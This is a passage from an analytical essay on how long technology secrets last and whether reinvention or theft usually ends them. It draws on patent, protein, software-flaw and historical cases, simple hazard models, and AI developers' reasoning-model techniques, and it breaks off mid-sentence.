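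The rate is much lower in patent data, at about 0.02%. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applications claimed substantially the same invention, the Patent Office opened a case called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Clancy calculates the rate by dividing 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 by about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period. He counts every decision as a duplicate invention, even the few in which the office found no real conflict.

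The gap between 0.02% and 2–3% probably comes more from what counts as "the same" than from any difference between inventors and scientists. Teams studying one protein are looking for a single right answer, whereas two engineers with the same problem can solve it in different ways and never claim the same invention, even if either solution would have given a rival what it wanted. The interference rate is therefore likely to be too low for technology secrets.

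Clancy also made a rough estimate of how often inventions are reinvented over a longer period. Patent examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application within roughly a decade. At most 57% of such rejections seem to have been serious enough to defeat the application, so at most about 8% of the patented inventions had been reinvented. He hesitates to give this figure much weight because some of the later applicants may have copied the earlier patent, and some people who could have reinvented the invention may have found the patent in a search and given up.

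| What researchers counted | Share with a double | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' current projects, 1966 | About 2.5% | One project |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% | Usually the last two to six months before publication |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, from 2007 | 5.6%, probably too high | One calendar year |
| Patent interferences, 1998–2014 | About 0.02% | While both applications were pending |
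| Patents blocking later applications | At most about 8% | About ten years |

### How long an idea stays unfound

These rates describe people who happen to be working on the same thing at the same time. A holder of a secret wants to know how long it will take until somebody else finds it. Clancy estimates this by imagining a researcher who has an idea and drops it. If the chance that someone else finds and publishes it is *p* each year, the chance that it is still unfound after *n* years is:

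(1 − *p*)^*n*

If an idea has a 2% chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is 0.98^20, or 67%. At 3% a year, it is 54%. Clancy also considers the case where the 2–3% applies to a two-year project, which halves the yearly chance and leaves between 74% and 82% of ideas unfound after twenty years. But if the yearly chance is 10%, which he suggests is possible for important ideas, only 12% remain unfound.

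Whether the weak form of the claim holds therefore depends heavily on *p*. The protein data suggest that Clancy's main estimate of *p* is too low. He treats 2.9% as the risk over about a year of work, but it covers only the months between upload and publication. If that period averages four months, the risk comes to about 8.5% a year, and only 17% of ideas would stay unfound for twenty years.

That may be too high, since two teams that respond to the same new technique tend to finish at about the same time. Hill and Stein also looked for teams that lost after collecting their data but before uploading a result, and found about 1.8 of these for every team that lost after uploading. Including them raises the risk to about 8% over roughly two years, which gives a second estimate of 4% a year. At that rate, 44% of ideas would stay unfound for twenty years. This second estimate is probably too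 low, because it leaves out teams that gave up when they lost. For protein structures, the yearly rate is probably between 4% and 9%.

Structural biology is unusually well suited to double discovery, because researchers choose from a known set of proteins and 91% of the structures come from the same technique. The rate of double discovery would be lower for a typical idea in another field.

The formula also assumes a constant rate. Clancy notes that a missed idea could become easier to find as people fill in the knowledge around it, or harder as the field moves on. The gas centrifuge is an example of an idea that became easier to find.

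### Why important ideas have more than one finder

Rivals usually want ideas that look valuable, and several kinds of evidence show that these are more likely than average ideas to be found twice.

The best evidence again comes from proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that proteins with more scientific potential attract more competition. According to Clancy, Hill and Stein measured potential by predicting how many citations a paper on each protein would get, using only information available before work began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Without that restriction, a discovery might look important only because two teams had made it and drawn attention to it. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group.

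Other results also suggest that more important work is more likely to be duplicated. Papers on proteins studied by competing teams received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other protein papers. Hagstrom found that the most-cited scientists were also more likely to have been beaten to a discovery. More valuable patents, by several measures, are also more likely to block a later application.

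The rate is far higher for famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia list and looked for other people who had attempted each one. He found parallel efforts for 105 of them. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or came close. The rate did not change much over time or between kinds of invention. Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, claiming that almost every significant new technology is invented by two or more independent teams at about the same time. Potter's count doesn't support that, because he found no parallel effort for 85 of his inventions.

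Potter's 105 cases also include many that would not have ended a secret. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs applied for a patent, but he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time. Other chemists tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. The 72 successes and near-successes are the better guide, although Potter had to rely on historians' judgment that the efforts were independent. He excluded cases of obvious copying, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock apparently began developing after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

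Another problem with Potter's count is that it has no time limit. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing about the earlier efforts. This is a genuine double, but anyone who had kept the telegraph secret for those 28 years would have considered the secrecy a success.

Clancy concludes that many people could discover the main ideas in science and technology, but few could discover the details. The earlier cases fit this quite well. The MIT group found the same trap door as Cocks but did not use his exponent, and the Saxons made hard-paste porcelain with a flux that the Chinese did not use. A rival who reinvents a technology may therefore get the same capability without learning the holder's recipe.

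Clancy also thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people look for them. Potter is less worried, since his list includes some inventions like this and the rate of repeat discovery is still high, though he calls this weak evidence. Differential cryptanalysis supports Clancy's view, since it stayed secret for a long time and few people outside governments were in a position to look for it.

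### Software flaws

Security flaws in software are the closest modern parallel to a technology secret. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a popular program can keep it secret and use it to break into computers. The secret is safe until someone else finds the same flaw, and it loses its value when the developer repairs the flaw. Thousands of flaws are known, so researchers can measure how often different people find the same one.

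Two 2017 studies of software flaws reached very different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and exploited. It estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a typical year. *Taking Stock*, a Harvard paper by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and the Android phone system. It found that at least two parties had independently discovered 15–20% of them within a year.

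If these rates stayed constant, about 56% of flaws would still be secret after ten years at the RAND rate, but only 11–20% at the Harvard rates.

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. The RAND flaws came from specialists who wanted to keep using them and had reason to prefer ones that others would miss. The Harvard flaws came from developers' own records of reported bugs, in programs that many people were searching at once, often for a reward. The studies also counted rediscovery differently. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only when somebody made it public, so it missed any that a second spy agency found and kept. RAND's figure better reflects the situation of someone holding a well-chosen secret, but it is probably too low.

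Both figures are out of date because they predate AI systems that can cheaply search large amounts of code for flaws. These systems greatly increase the number of searches, which should raise the rate of rediscovery. Two parties running similar models on the same program may also find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so the rate could rise faster than the number of searches. Developers can use the same tools to remove flaws before anyone exploits them, which would make a holder's secret worthless sooner even if no rival found it.

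### What isolation does to research

A secret keeps a rival from learning one method, but wars and political divisions can separate whole communities of researchers for years. We can use these separations to test whether researchers still make the same discoveries when they are cut off from each other.

The First World War split European and American science. Scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences that included both sides largely stopped. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, who found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. They also compared paper titles, all translated into English. Before the war, a typical paper was about as similar to the closest papers from the opposing countries as to the closest ones from its own. Its similarity to the other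 side's papers then fell every year until the war ended. After that the gap stopped growing, but it did not fully close.

If the general state of knowledge were enough to produce a discovery, the two sides should have kept working on much the same things even when isolated from each other. But isolation may not fully explain why their work diverged, because the war also gave each side new problems to solve. Similar titles are also only a rough sign of similar discoveries.

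Soviet and American mathematicians worked apart for much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov began producing important results in probability in the 1930s and trained a generation of students in Moscow, including Vladimir Arnold, who opened up a new branch of geometry. According to a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran that Clancy quotes, Americans did much less work in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for twenty years. He had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, and then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

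That is one story, and there is evidence on the other side. American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more once contact resumed, but their total output and its influence did not change much. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that Americans may have found them independently. Independent discovery would fit the evidence that important ideas have more than one discoverer.

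### Wartime patent secrecy

The American government provided a more direct test during the Second World War. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order an applicant not to disclose an invention if officials thought publication might harm national defence. Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, reports that the office issued these orders for more than 11,000 applications, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Applicants could not appeal, and from August 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The government lifted almost all the orders when the war ended.

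Because secret inventions were more valuable than average, Gross compared secret patents from different years rather than comparing them with other patents. Someone who applied in 1940 could have to keep an invention secret for about five years, but a 1945 applicant had to wait only a few months. He found that later inventors were 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940. Applications that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such difference, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference.

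Longer secrecy therefore seems to have reduced later work that built on an invention. If outsiders had quickly reinvented most of these inventions and developed them further, secrecy should have made less difference. Another possible explanation is that some outsiders reinvented a secret device and patented their own version, which later inventors cited instead.

Gross also checked whether the secrets had leaked, by searching Google's collection of digitised books for new words from the titles of secret patents. Writers used these words more from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended, and the increase lasted. This suggests that the ideas had stayed out of public view until then. But an enemy could have had the same invention without leaving a trace in Gross's data, since a rival who reinvented a radar component in wartime would hardly have published a book about it. His evidence shows that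 secrecy slowed other inventors for up to five years, which is compatible with a yearly reinvention rate of either 2% or 10%.

### What separate groups have in common

Merton named three conditions that make a discovery likely: the necessary knowledge, the necessary tools, and enough people paying attention to the problem. These conditions easily explain most of the double discoveries in Potter's list. Once people understood the basic properties of electricity, many thought of using it to send messages or make light. Explosions in mines led several inventors to work on safety lamps. Inventors with the same problem also had much the same materials to work with, so they often arrived at similar solutions.

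New instruments can also lead several people to the same discovery. Four astronomers discovered sunspots at about the same time, and *The theory of multiples* attributes this partly to the telescopes of 1611, which had become good enough to show small details on the sun. Copernicus's theory had also given astronomers a new reason to look.

Demand alone is not enough to produce a discovery. European governments badly wanted a way for sailors to find their longitude at sea, which encouraged Newton to study the motion of the moon. But *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains that he could not have developed his lunar theory without the physics in his *Principia*, and that inaccurate astronomical measurements still limited the theory. The Medici likewise wanted to make porcelain but lacked some of the knowledge they needed.

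These conditions suggest which secrets should last. If the holder used public knowledge and ordinary tools to solve a problem that others shared, a rival can do the same. A secret that depends on an instrument only the holder has is safer, until someone builds another. Lemley notes that inventions with only one inventor often began with an accident or a mistake in an experiment. A methodical rival has no particular reason to repeat the mistake. Exceptional ability also matters. Merton thought it might take many lesser scientists to make the discoveries of one genius, though he did not think geniuses were indispensable.

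### Knowing that a solution exists

A rival who hears that someone has solved a problem knows that it can be solved, which the first discoverer did not. One of the clearest examples comes from sixteenth-century Italy, where mathematicians could win money and reputation by challenging one another to public contests, so a method that nobody else knew was worth keeping secret.

Around 1515, Scipione del Ferro, who taught at the university in Bologna, found a rule for solving one type of cubic equation:

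*x*³ + *px* = *q*

The rule for solving *x*³ + *px* = *q* is to find two numbers whose difference is *q* and whose product is (*p*/3)³. The solution is the difference between their cube roots. For *x*³ + 6*x* = 20, the two numbers must differ by 20 and have a product of 8. They are about 20.392 and 0.392, with cube roots of about 2.732 and 0.732. The difference between the cube roots is 2, which solves the equation because 2³ + 6 × 2 = 20.

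Del Ferro did not publish the rule, but he told a few people, including his pupil Antonio Maria Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice, and set him thirty problems that all needed the rule. Tartaglia had heard that Fior had a rule from a great mathematician, and by his own account this made him search for one in earnest. He found the rule shortly before the deadline and won the contest.

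The secret had lasted about twenty years, long enough to count as long-held, and prompted reinvention ended it. Tartaglia is the main source for his own discovery and had an obvious interest in being believed. But if Fior, who lost to him, knew that somebody had given Tartaglia the rule, he would have had good reason to say so.

Knowing that a rule existed made it more worthwhile to look for one. Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a one in five chance that a rule exists, and that if it does, a month's work would give him an even chance of finding it. His chance of success is 10%, and he may well prefer to do something else. Once he knows that a rival has the rule, the same month gives him a 50% chance. The search is no easier, but he is much more likely to begin it and less likely to give up. Tartaglia also had a more specific hint, because Fior's problems showed him which type of equation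 the rule could solve.

A public release can also encourage rivals by showing that something is possible. OpenAI's o1 model did this in 2024 by showing that an AI system could be trained to reason at length before answering. This encouragement helps most when rivals already have nearly everything else they need. Tartaglia needed only algebra and time. Europeans knew for centuries that porcelain could be made, but they still needed a hotter furnace to make it. Even in mathematics, knowing that something is possible may not be enough, since GCHQ's experts had Ellis's proof for more than three years before Cocks found a method.

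## Whether the known cases are a fair sample

The table lists thirteen secrets that lasted at least ten years, including differential cryptanalysis and del Ferro's rule for cubic equations. Each period runs from when the holder had a working method until the first rival had one or the holder lost the method.

| Secret | Holder | Years held | How it ended | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk-making | China | Many centuries | Unknown | – |
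| Chinese porcelain | China | Centuries | Unknown (Korea was probably the first rival) | – |
| Greek fire | Byzantine Empire | More than 500 | Outright loss | Medium |
| Blown mirrors | Venice | Decades at least | Defection | Medium |
| Rule for cubic equations | Del Ferro and his pupils | About 20 | Prompted reinvention | Medium |
| Obstetric forceps | The Chamberlen family | About 60 | Voluntary disclosure, by sale | Medium |
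| Meissen porcelain | Saxony | 11 | Defection | High |
| Cast steel | English steelmakers | About 70 | Prompted reinvention | Low |
| Machine-made bronze powder | Henry Bessemer | About 35 | Unknown | – |
| Attack on the Vigenère cipher | Charles Babbage | 17, or possibly 9 | Independent reinvention | High |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | About 16 | Independent reinvention | High |
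| Fogbank | United States | About 20 | Outright loss | Low |
| Stealth aircraft | United States | About 30 | Mixed | Low |

### The new cases

Greek fire was a liquid that burned even on water. Byzantine ships sprayed it at their enemies from about 672. Arabs and Bulgars captured some of the fireships but never managed to copy the weapon. The Byzantines divided up the knowledge so that nobody knew the whole system. Greek fire disappears from accounts of battles in the early 1200s, possibly because the Byzantines had forgotten how to make it.

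The United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads from the 1970s and 1980s. When the government decided in 1996 to refurbish the warheads, nearly everyone who had made Fogbank had left, and few records remained. American scientists had to work out again how to make it. Confidence that no other country had Fogbank is low, because a foreign laboratory could have had it without anyone saying so.

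The Chamberlens, a family of medical men in London, invented a forceps for delivering babies stuck in the birth canal, perhaps around 1630. They brought it to births in an ornate box so that nobody could see it, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell the secret in Paris for 10,000 crowns, according to History Today's *Doctor Chamberlen's Forceps*. The surgeon who tested him chose a woman with a deformed pelvis whose baby had been stuck for days. Mother and child died, and Chamberlen went home without selling the secret.

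He sold the forceps to a group of Dutch surgeons around 1694, according to the historian Adrian Wilson. Hektoen International says instead that he cheated the Dutch by selling them only one of the two blades, and that his son, having no male heir, let the secret out in the early 1700s. That would extend the secret's life to about a century, but the conclusion would be the same, because the family gave up the secret willingly in both versions.

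Cast steel is the least certain of the reinventions. Benjamin Huntsman, an English clockmaker, learned to make it in clay crucibles near Sheffield in the 1740s. English makers were still guarding the method when Friedrich Krupp began his own experiments in Germany, and he was producing it by about 1815. Krupp knew the English could make cast steel, so this counts as prompted reinvention. But he may have had help, and another foreign maker may have succeeded before him.

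Before he became famous for his steel process, Bessemer made bronze powder, a fine brass powder used as imitation gold. His main competitors were in the Bavarian towns of Fürth and Nuremberg, where workers beat the metal into thin leaf by hand before grinding it. Roth reports in *Sir Henry's Secret Pot of Gold* that a metal beater swung his hammer more than 50,000 times a day. Bessemer's machines, with three attendants, produced as much as eighty men could by the old method.

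Bessemer wrote in his autobiography that he did not patent the machines because nobody could tell from a powder which machine had made it, so he could not have proved that a competitor was using his invention. Instead, he kept the process secret and made the machines automatic so that he would not need skilled workers. He hired his wife's three brothers and paid them far more than the manual labour was worth. According to Roth, only five people ever entered the factory.

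A Bavarian visitor watched Bessemer's bronze powder factory from a pub across the street and offered his engine driver a reward for information. Bessemer met the visitor, pretended to be an outside engineer and described a process that did not work. The secret lasted about 35 years. Bessemer first sold the powder at 80 shillings a pound, and by the time he wrote his autobiography the price was less than three shillings. The fall suggests that rivals had caught up by then, but it doesn't show how.

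Babbage, best known for designing mechanical computers, found a way to break the Vigenère cipher, which had resisted codebreakers since the sixteenth century. The cipher moves each letter of a message along the alphabet by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword. If a word appears twice and lines up with the same part of the keyword each time, it produces the same scrambled letters, and the distance between the copies is a multiple of the keyword's length. A codebreaker who finds several such repeats can work out the length. If the keyword has five letters, every fifth letter of the message has moved by the same amount, and counting which letters are most common reveals how far.

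Friedrich Kasiski published this method in 1863. According to Plan 28's *Babbage as code breaker* (2013), he found it independently, nine years after Babbage, who broke the cipher in 1854 when a Bristol dentist who thought he had invented a new cipher challenged him to. A nine-year gap would be just too short for the table. But Michigan Tech dates Babbage's success to 1846, and Franksen's *Babbage and cryptography. Or, the mystery of Admiral Beaufort's cipher* (1993) says that he was ahead of any known publication "by a wide margin". Babbage may not have meant to keep the method secret so long, since he planned a book on codebreaking but never wrote it. Franksen also discusses whether Babbage worked as a codebreaker during the Crimean War, which would have given him a reason to stay silent.

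Stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect, came out of an American programme that began in 1974. According to Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), the Soviets knew about the programme by 1975 from the American trade press. Some of the theory came from Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military institute, who had openly published a better way of calculating how objects scatter radar waves. American designers read his work in translation.

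Building the aircraft was harder. The parts had to fit with unprecedented precision, and many of the radar-absorbing materials behaved differently as temperature and humidity changed. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's advanced design group, said the Soviets could not have copied an earlier aircraft, the SR-71, even from the blueprints, because they could not work titanium well enough. The first American stealth fighter flew in 1981 and China's first in 2011. China had a large aircraft industry, and American officials accuse it of stealing designs, so the case is mixed.

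### The count

Reinvention ended four of the thirteen secrets, and defection ended two. Two holders lost their secrets, and one sold its secret. One case is mixed, and three endings are unknown. None clearly ended in theft by spies or through copied documents.

This only partly supports the strong form of the claim. Reinvention ended four of the nine secrets with a clear verdict, more than any other cause but not a majority. Theft and defection ended two.

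That lead disappears if prompted reinvention is counted separately, leaving two cases each of independent reinvention, prompted reinvention and defection. Both independent cases are methods of breaking ciphers, and codebreakers have good reason to hide even the existence of a new method. Manufacturers cannot hide what they sell, which alone may make independent reinvention rare among their long-held secrets.

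The four mixed or unknown cases could also change the result. Counting all four as reinventions would give eight reinventions and two thefts or defections, while counting them all as thefts or defections would give four reinventions and six thefts or defections.

The tally also depends on the rule that a secret ends with its first rival. If later rivals counted separately, porcelain in Saxony and the hydrogen bombs of China and France would add three prompted reinventions, and silk in Byzantium would add a theft. Reinvention would then lead theft by seven to three. But a few technologies with many followers, such as the gas centrifuge, could dominate that count.

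The table is not a random sample. It contains secrets that historians found interesting and for which some evidence survives, and most of the holders were European or American. Even a random sample of six cases would prove little, because if reinvention and defection were equally likely, four or more of the six would be reinventions about a third of the time.

### Why leaky secrets are missing

A secret that leaks early never becomes long-held, so the American fission bomb is not in the table. A simple model shows how much this can distort the count.

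Suppose half of all secrets are leaky, with a theft hazard of 30% a year, and half are tight, with a theft hazard of 1%. Rivals reinvent both kinds at a rate of 5% a year. Theft then ends 0.30/0.35, or 86%, of the leaky secrets and 0.01/0.06, or 17%, of the tight ones. Across both groups, theft ends about 51% of secrets.

To find what happens to the long-held ones, one needs to know how many of each kind survive. If the total hazard is *h* per year, the chance that a secret lasts *T* years is:

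e^(−*hT*)

For a leaky secret, *h* is 0.35, so its chance of lasting twenty years is e^(−7), or about one in 1,100. For a tight secret, *h* is 0.06 and the chance is e^(−1.2), or 30%. Nearly all the secrets that last twenty years are therefore tight, and reinvention ends about 83% of them. The next table shows the results for 1,000 secrets, half of each kind.

| Secrets | Number | Ended by theft | Ended by reinvention | Share ended by reinvention |
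|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 512 | 488 | 49% |
| Those that last at least 10 years | 290 | 59 | 231 | 80% |
| Those that last at least 20 years | 151 | 25 | 126 | 83% |

The strong form of the claim can therefore be true of long-held secrets but false of secrets in general. In this model, rivals are no better at reinventing long-held secrets than other secrets. Reinvention ends most long-held secrets only because thieves have already taken nearly all the secrets that are easy to steal.

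Someone with a new secret does not yet know whether it is leaky, so the record of long-held secrets could be dangerously reassuring. In the model, a leaky secret lasts less than three years on average, but it would last twenty if its holder could stop all theft. The weak form fails for such a secret, because reinvention would not have ended it soon.

The same effect can also understate the share of secrets that end by reinvention. Suppose that every secret has a theft hazard of 5% a year, and that the reinvention hazard is 30% a year for half of the secrets and 1% for the other half. Reinvention then ends 51% of all secrets, but theft ends 83% of those that last twenty years, because rivals have already reinvented nearly all the easy ones. Public-key cryptography is missing from the table for this reason.

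Whether the table favors theft or reinvention therefore depends on which varies more from secret to secret. Both vary a great deal. Bessemer had to trust only a few relatives and employees, while the Manhattan Project had to trust thousands of people. Soviet physicists found the principle of the hydrogen bomb within about three years, but Europeans took centuries to work out how to make porcelain. The model shows that selection could explain reinvention's lead in the table, but nobody can tell whether it does without data on short-lived secrets.

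### Secrets and thefts that nobody knows about

Nobody can count a secret that its holder never reveals. Babbage did not publish his attack on the Vigenère cipher, and it came to light more than a century later, according to Singh's *The Black Chamber*. Historians long assumed that the Chamberlens had invented the forceps but had no proof until 1813, when a set of the family's instruments turned up under the floorboards of their old house in Essex.

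Secrets that are still intact are also missing from the table. In the model, 30% of the tight secrets last more than twenty years, so a historian looking back after twenty years would know nothing about them. The table may therefore make long-held secrets look less durable than they are.

These gaps probably also bias the sample towards reinvention, because cases that end in reinvention are more likely to become public than cases that end in theft. Once outsiders had published differential cryptanalysis, IBM's designers had little left to protect and could take credit for having known about it sixteen years earlier. A government that discovers a theft has less reason to announce it, since doing so would be embarrassing and might show the spies what it knows.

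Successful thieves may also claim to have invented the technology themselves. By the early 1730s, practitioners in the Dutch Republic, France and England were using versions of the Chamberlens' instruments. Wilson found that only one claimed to have invented his independently, and that all the others concealed how they got theirs. Some may have bought the secret from the Dutch surgeons, who kept selling it privately until about 1750. Others may have copied an instrument or bribed a servant.

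A few false claims of invention would be enough to reverse the count. Suppose that half of all thieves and defectors pass themselves off as inventors. Then, alongside the two known defections, we would expect two of the four apparent reinventions to be thefts or defections as well. The true count would be four thefts or defections and two reinventions.

The individual cases make it unlikely that the apparent reinventions relied on leaks or theft. Kasiski would have had to see the unpublished papers of an Englishman whose work remained unknown for a century. Biham and Shamir published their attack in full, and the IBM designer who later said his team had known about it did not accuse them of taking it. The independence of Tartaglia and Krupp is easier to doubt. Fior or another of del Ferro's confidants could have inadvertently revealed something to Tartaglia, and Krupp could have hired someone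 who had worked in England. If both had such help, only the two codebreaking methods would still count as reinvention.

Other biases make theft look more common than it was. Spies make a better story than years of failed experiments, which may be why writers have added so much to the tale of the silkworm eggs. Rivals also accuse each other falsely. When Bessemer visited Fürth, a local man accused him of offering a worker 2,000 thalers to bring the town's methods to England. Bessemer told the magistrate that he spoke no German and had no use for a method so much slower than his own, and the magistrate dismissed the charge. Bessemer suspected that someone had invented it in revenge for the trick he had played on the spy. This is Bessemer's own account, but if he had lost the case, Fürth's bronze powder might now appear on lists of stolen secrets.

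### More searchers, and more thieves

The hazard of reinvention also depends on how many groups are trying. If each of *N* groups has a yearly chance *r* of finding the method, and they search independently, the average wait until one of them succeeds is:

1/(*N* × *r*)

If each group reinvents a secret at a rate of 5% a year, a single group takes twenty years on average, and the first of ten groups takes two. Some of the secrets in the table, such as differential cryptanalysis and del Ferro's rule, may have lasted mainly because few groups were working on them. A secret can also last because rivals did not think it worth pursuing.

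The formula underestimates the wait if the groups think alike. If ten groups form five pairs, and both groups in each pair always try the same things, there are effectively five groups, and the average wait doubles to four years.

A blind spot that all the groups share has a much larger effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approach every group is using cannot work, and that if it can, each group has a 10% chance of success a year. The average rate per group is still 5%. If ten groups searched independently at that rate, the chance that all of them would still be searching after ten years would be less than 1%. With the shared blind spot, it is about 50%, because if the approach cannot work, no group can succeed until someone tries a different one.

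Westwick describes a blind spot of this kind at Lockheed. Experienced engineers there insisted that airflow should determine an aircraft's shape, and their insistence had suppressed earlier work on stealth. The company overcame their resistance only when managers put radar experts in charge. Any other aircraft company whose engineers had the same training would probably have made the same mistake, so counting companies would have overstated the number of independent attempts.

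Samples can also mislead every rival in the same way. In the early nineteenth century, Joseph von Fraunhofer, a German optician, sold small discs of very pure glass for lenses and kept his method secret. The discs had shiny tops and rounded edges, as though he had melted the glass in small dishes until it was very runny. According to Bessemer, he actually made a large pot of glass, let it cool, sawed it into slices, ground out the flaws and only then softened each piece in a dish.

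The British scientist Michael Faraday tried to make such glass and failed. Bessemer was convinced that the discs had misled Faraday, and that he would probably have succeeded if he had never seen one. That is only Bessemer's guess, but ten laboratories with the same disc could easily have drawn the same wrong conclusion. The Florentine and French potters who mistook porcelain for a kind of glass had a similar problem.

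Keeping groups apart can make their work more varied. The Pentagon kept Lockheed and Northrop apart while they worked on stealth. Lockheed built an aircraft from flat panels, while Northrop, where airflow specialists had more influence, preferred curved surfaces. Both designs worked. But officials who liked Lockheed's idea for an all-wing aircraft dropped hints about it to Northrop, which later used the idea for its B-2 bomber. Such hints can save a group time, but they make its work less independent.

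More rivals also mean more potential thieves. If each of ten rivals has a 5% chance a year of reinventing a method and a 1% chance of stealing it, the total hazard is 60% a year and the secret lasts about twenty months on average. With one such rival, it would last almost seventeen years on average. Reinvention ends 83% of secrets in both cases, because adding rivals raises both hazards in the same proportion.

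Shared blind spots lower reinvention's share. If the ten rivals think so much alike that they amount to only three independent research groups, the hazard of reinvention falls from 50% to 15% a year. They can still try to steal the method in ten different ways, so the hazard of theft stays at 10%, and reinvention's share falls from 83% to 60%. But thieves can face a shared obstacle too. If every firm in Fürth had sent a spy to London, each spy would have had to get the secret from the same few people.

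## How the secrets of AI developers have ended so far

Bessemer's competitors could buy his bronze powder, but they could not tell from it how his machines worked. AI developers reveal more when they sell their products, because a rival can send a model millions of questions and keep the answers. A rival can also hire the people who built the model. Large language models are too new for any secret about them to have lasted ten years, but a few secrets have ended recently, and the people involved still disagree about how.

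### Reasoning models

The best-known of these secrets was a way of training a model to think at length before answering. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. At that stage it often gets hard maths problems wrong if it answers straight away, and does better if it writes out its working. OpenAI found a way to improve this working with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions. After enough rounds, the model produces long chains of reasoning in which it checks its steps and drops approaches that fail.

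OpenAI had Q*, an early version of its reasoning technique, by November 2023, and announced the first product based on the technique, o1, in September 2024. Buck and Anders count this as ten months of secrecy in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They also heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed other companies already knew the technique. Structural biologists similarly overestimated how likely another team was to beat them.

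In its announcement, OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the method, showed that results kept improving with more training and more time to think, and printed several of the model's chains of reasoning in full. It showed customers only summaries of such chains, but rivals now knew roughly what kind of solution to look for and that it would repay a large investment.

Other developers quickly caught up with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. In November 2024 the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba each released a preview of a reasoning model, and Google released an experimental one in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on standard tests of maths and programming. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and a paper on the method. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, described a similar method the same week.

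No rival is known to have had anything comparable during the ten months before the announcement, but four did within about four months of it. The hint therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. But developers also had better models to start from by then. DeepSeek, for example, did not release the model it built R1 on until December 2024.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that DeepSeek worked out the method itself. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He knew what those ideas were, and his company gained nothing by admitting this. But he credited DeepSeek with finding only some of them, and he was judging from DeepSeek's own paper.

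DeepSeek had also published one of the main ingredients in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Its paper *DeepSeekMath* describes a training method in which the model attempts the same problem several times and each attempt gets a grade relative to the others:

grade = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a grade of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then pushes the model strongly towards what it did in the two successes and mildly away from what it did in the six failures. An earlier method, which OpenAI published in 2017, usually needed a second large model to estimate how well the first should do. Comparing attempts with each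 other removes the need for that second model.

At first the method only raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from about 47% to 52%. DeepSeek had an important part of the answer for most of a year before applying it to a much larger model and matching o1's results.

The most persuasive technical evidence is an experiment in the R1 paper. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model trained only to predict text, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's score on an American maths competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. OpenAI's outputs could have contributed to this result only if they were in the text the model had already been trained on.

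Just Security, a website on national-security law and policy, reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied having trained R1 by copying such outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included some text written by OpenAI's models.

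In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation. Their joint advisory on Chinese distillation lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and its predecessor, V3. The list does not include o1, and at least eight of the twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but in that case most of the list has no bearing on how DeepSeek first matched o1.

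R1 is therefore best counted as prompted reinvention. DeepSeek may have used some of OpenAI's outputs, but its own experiment shows that it could get most of the capability without imitating o1's reasoning. The secret lasted about fourteen months, or twelve if DeepSeek's preview counts as the first working rival.

### The Chinchilla scaling laws

An earlier secret concerned how to spend a fixed amount of computing power. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

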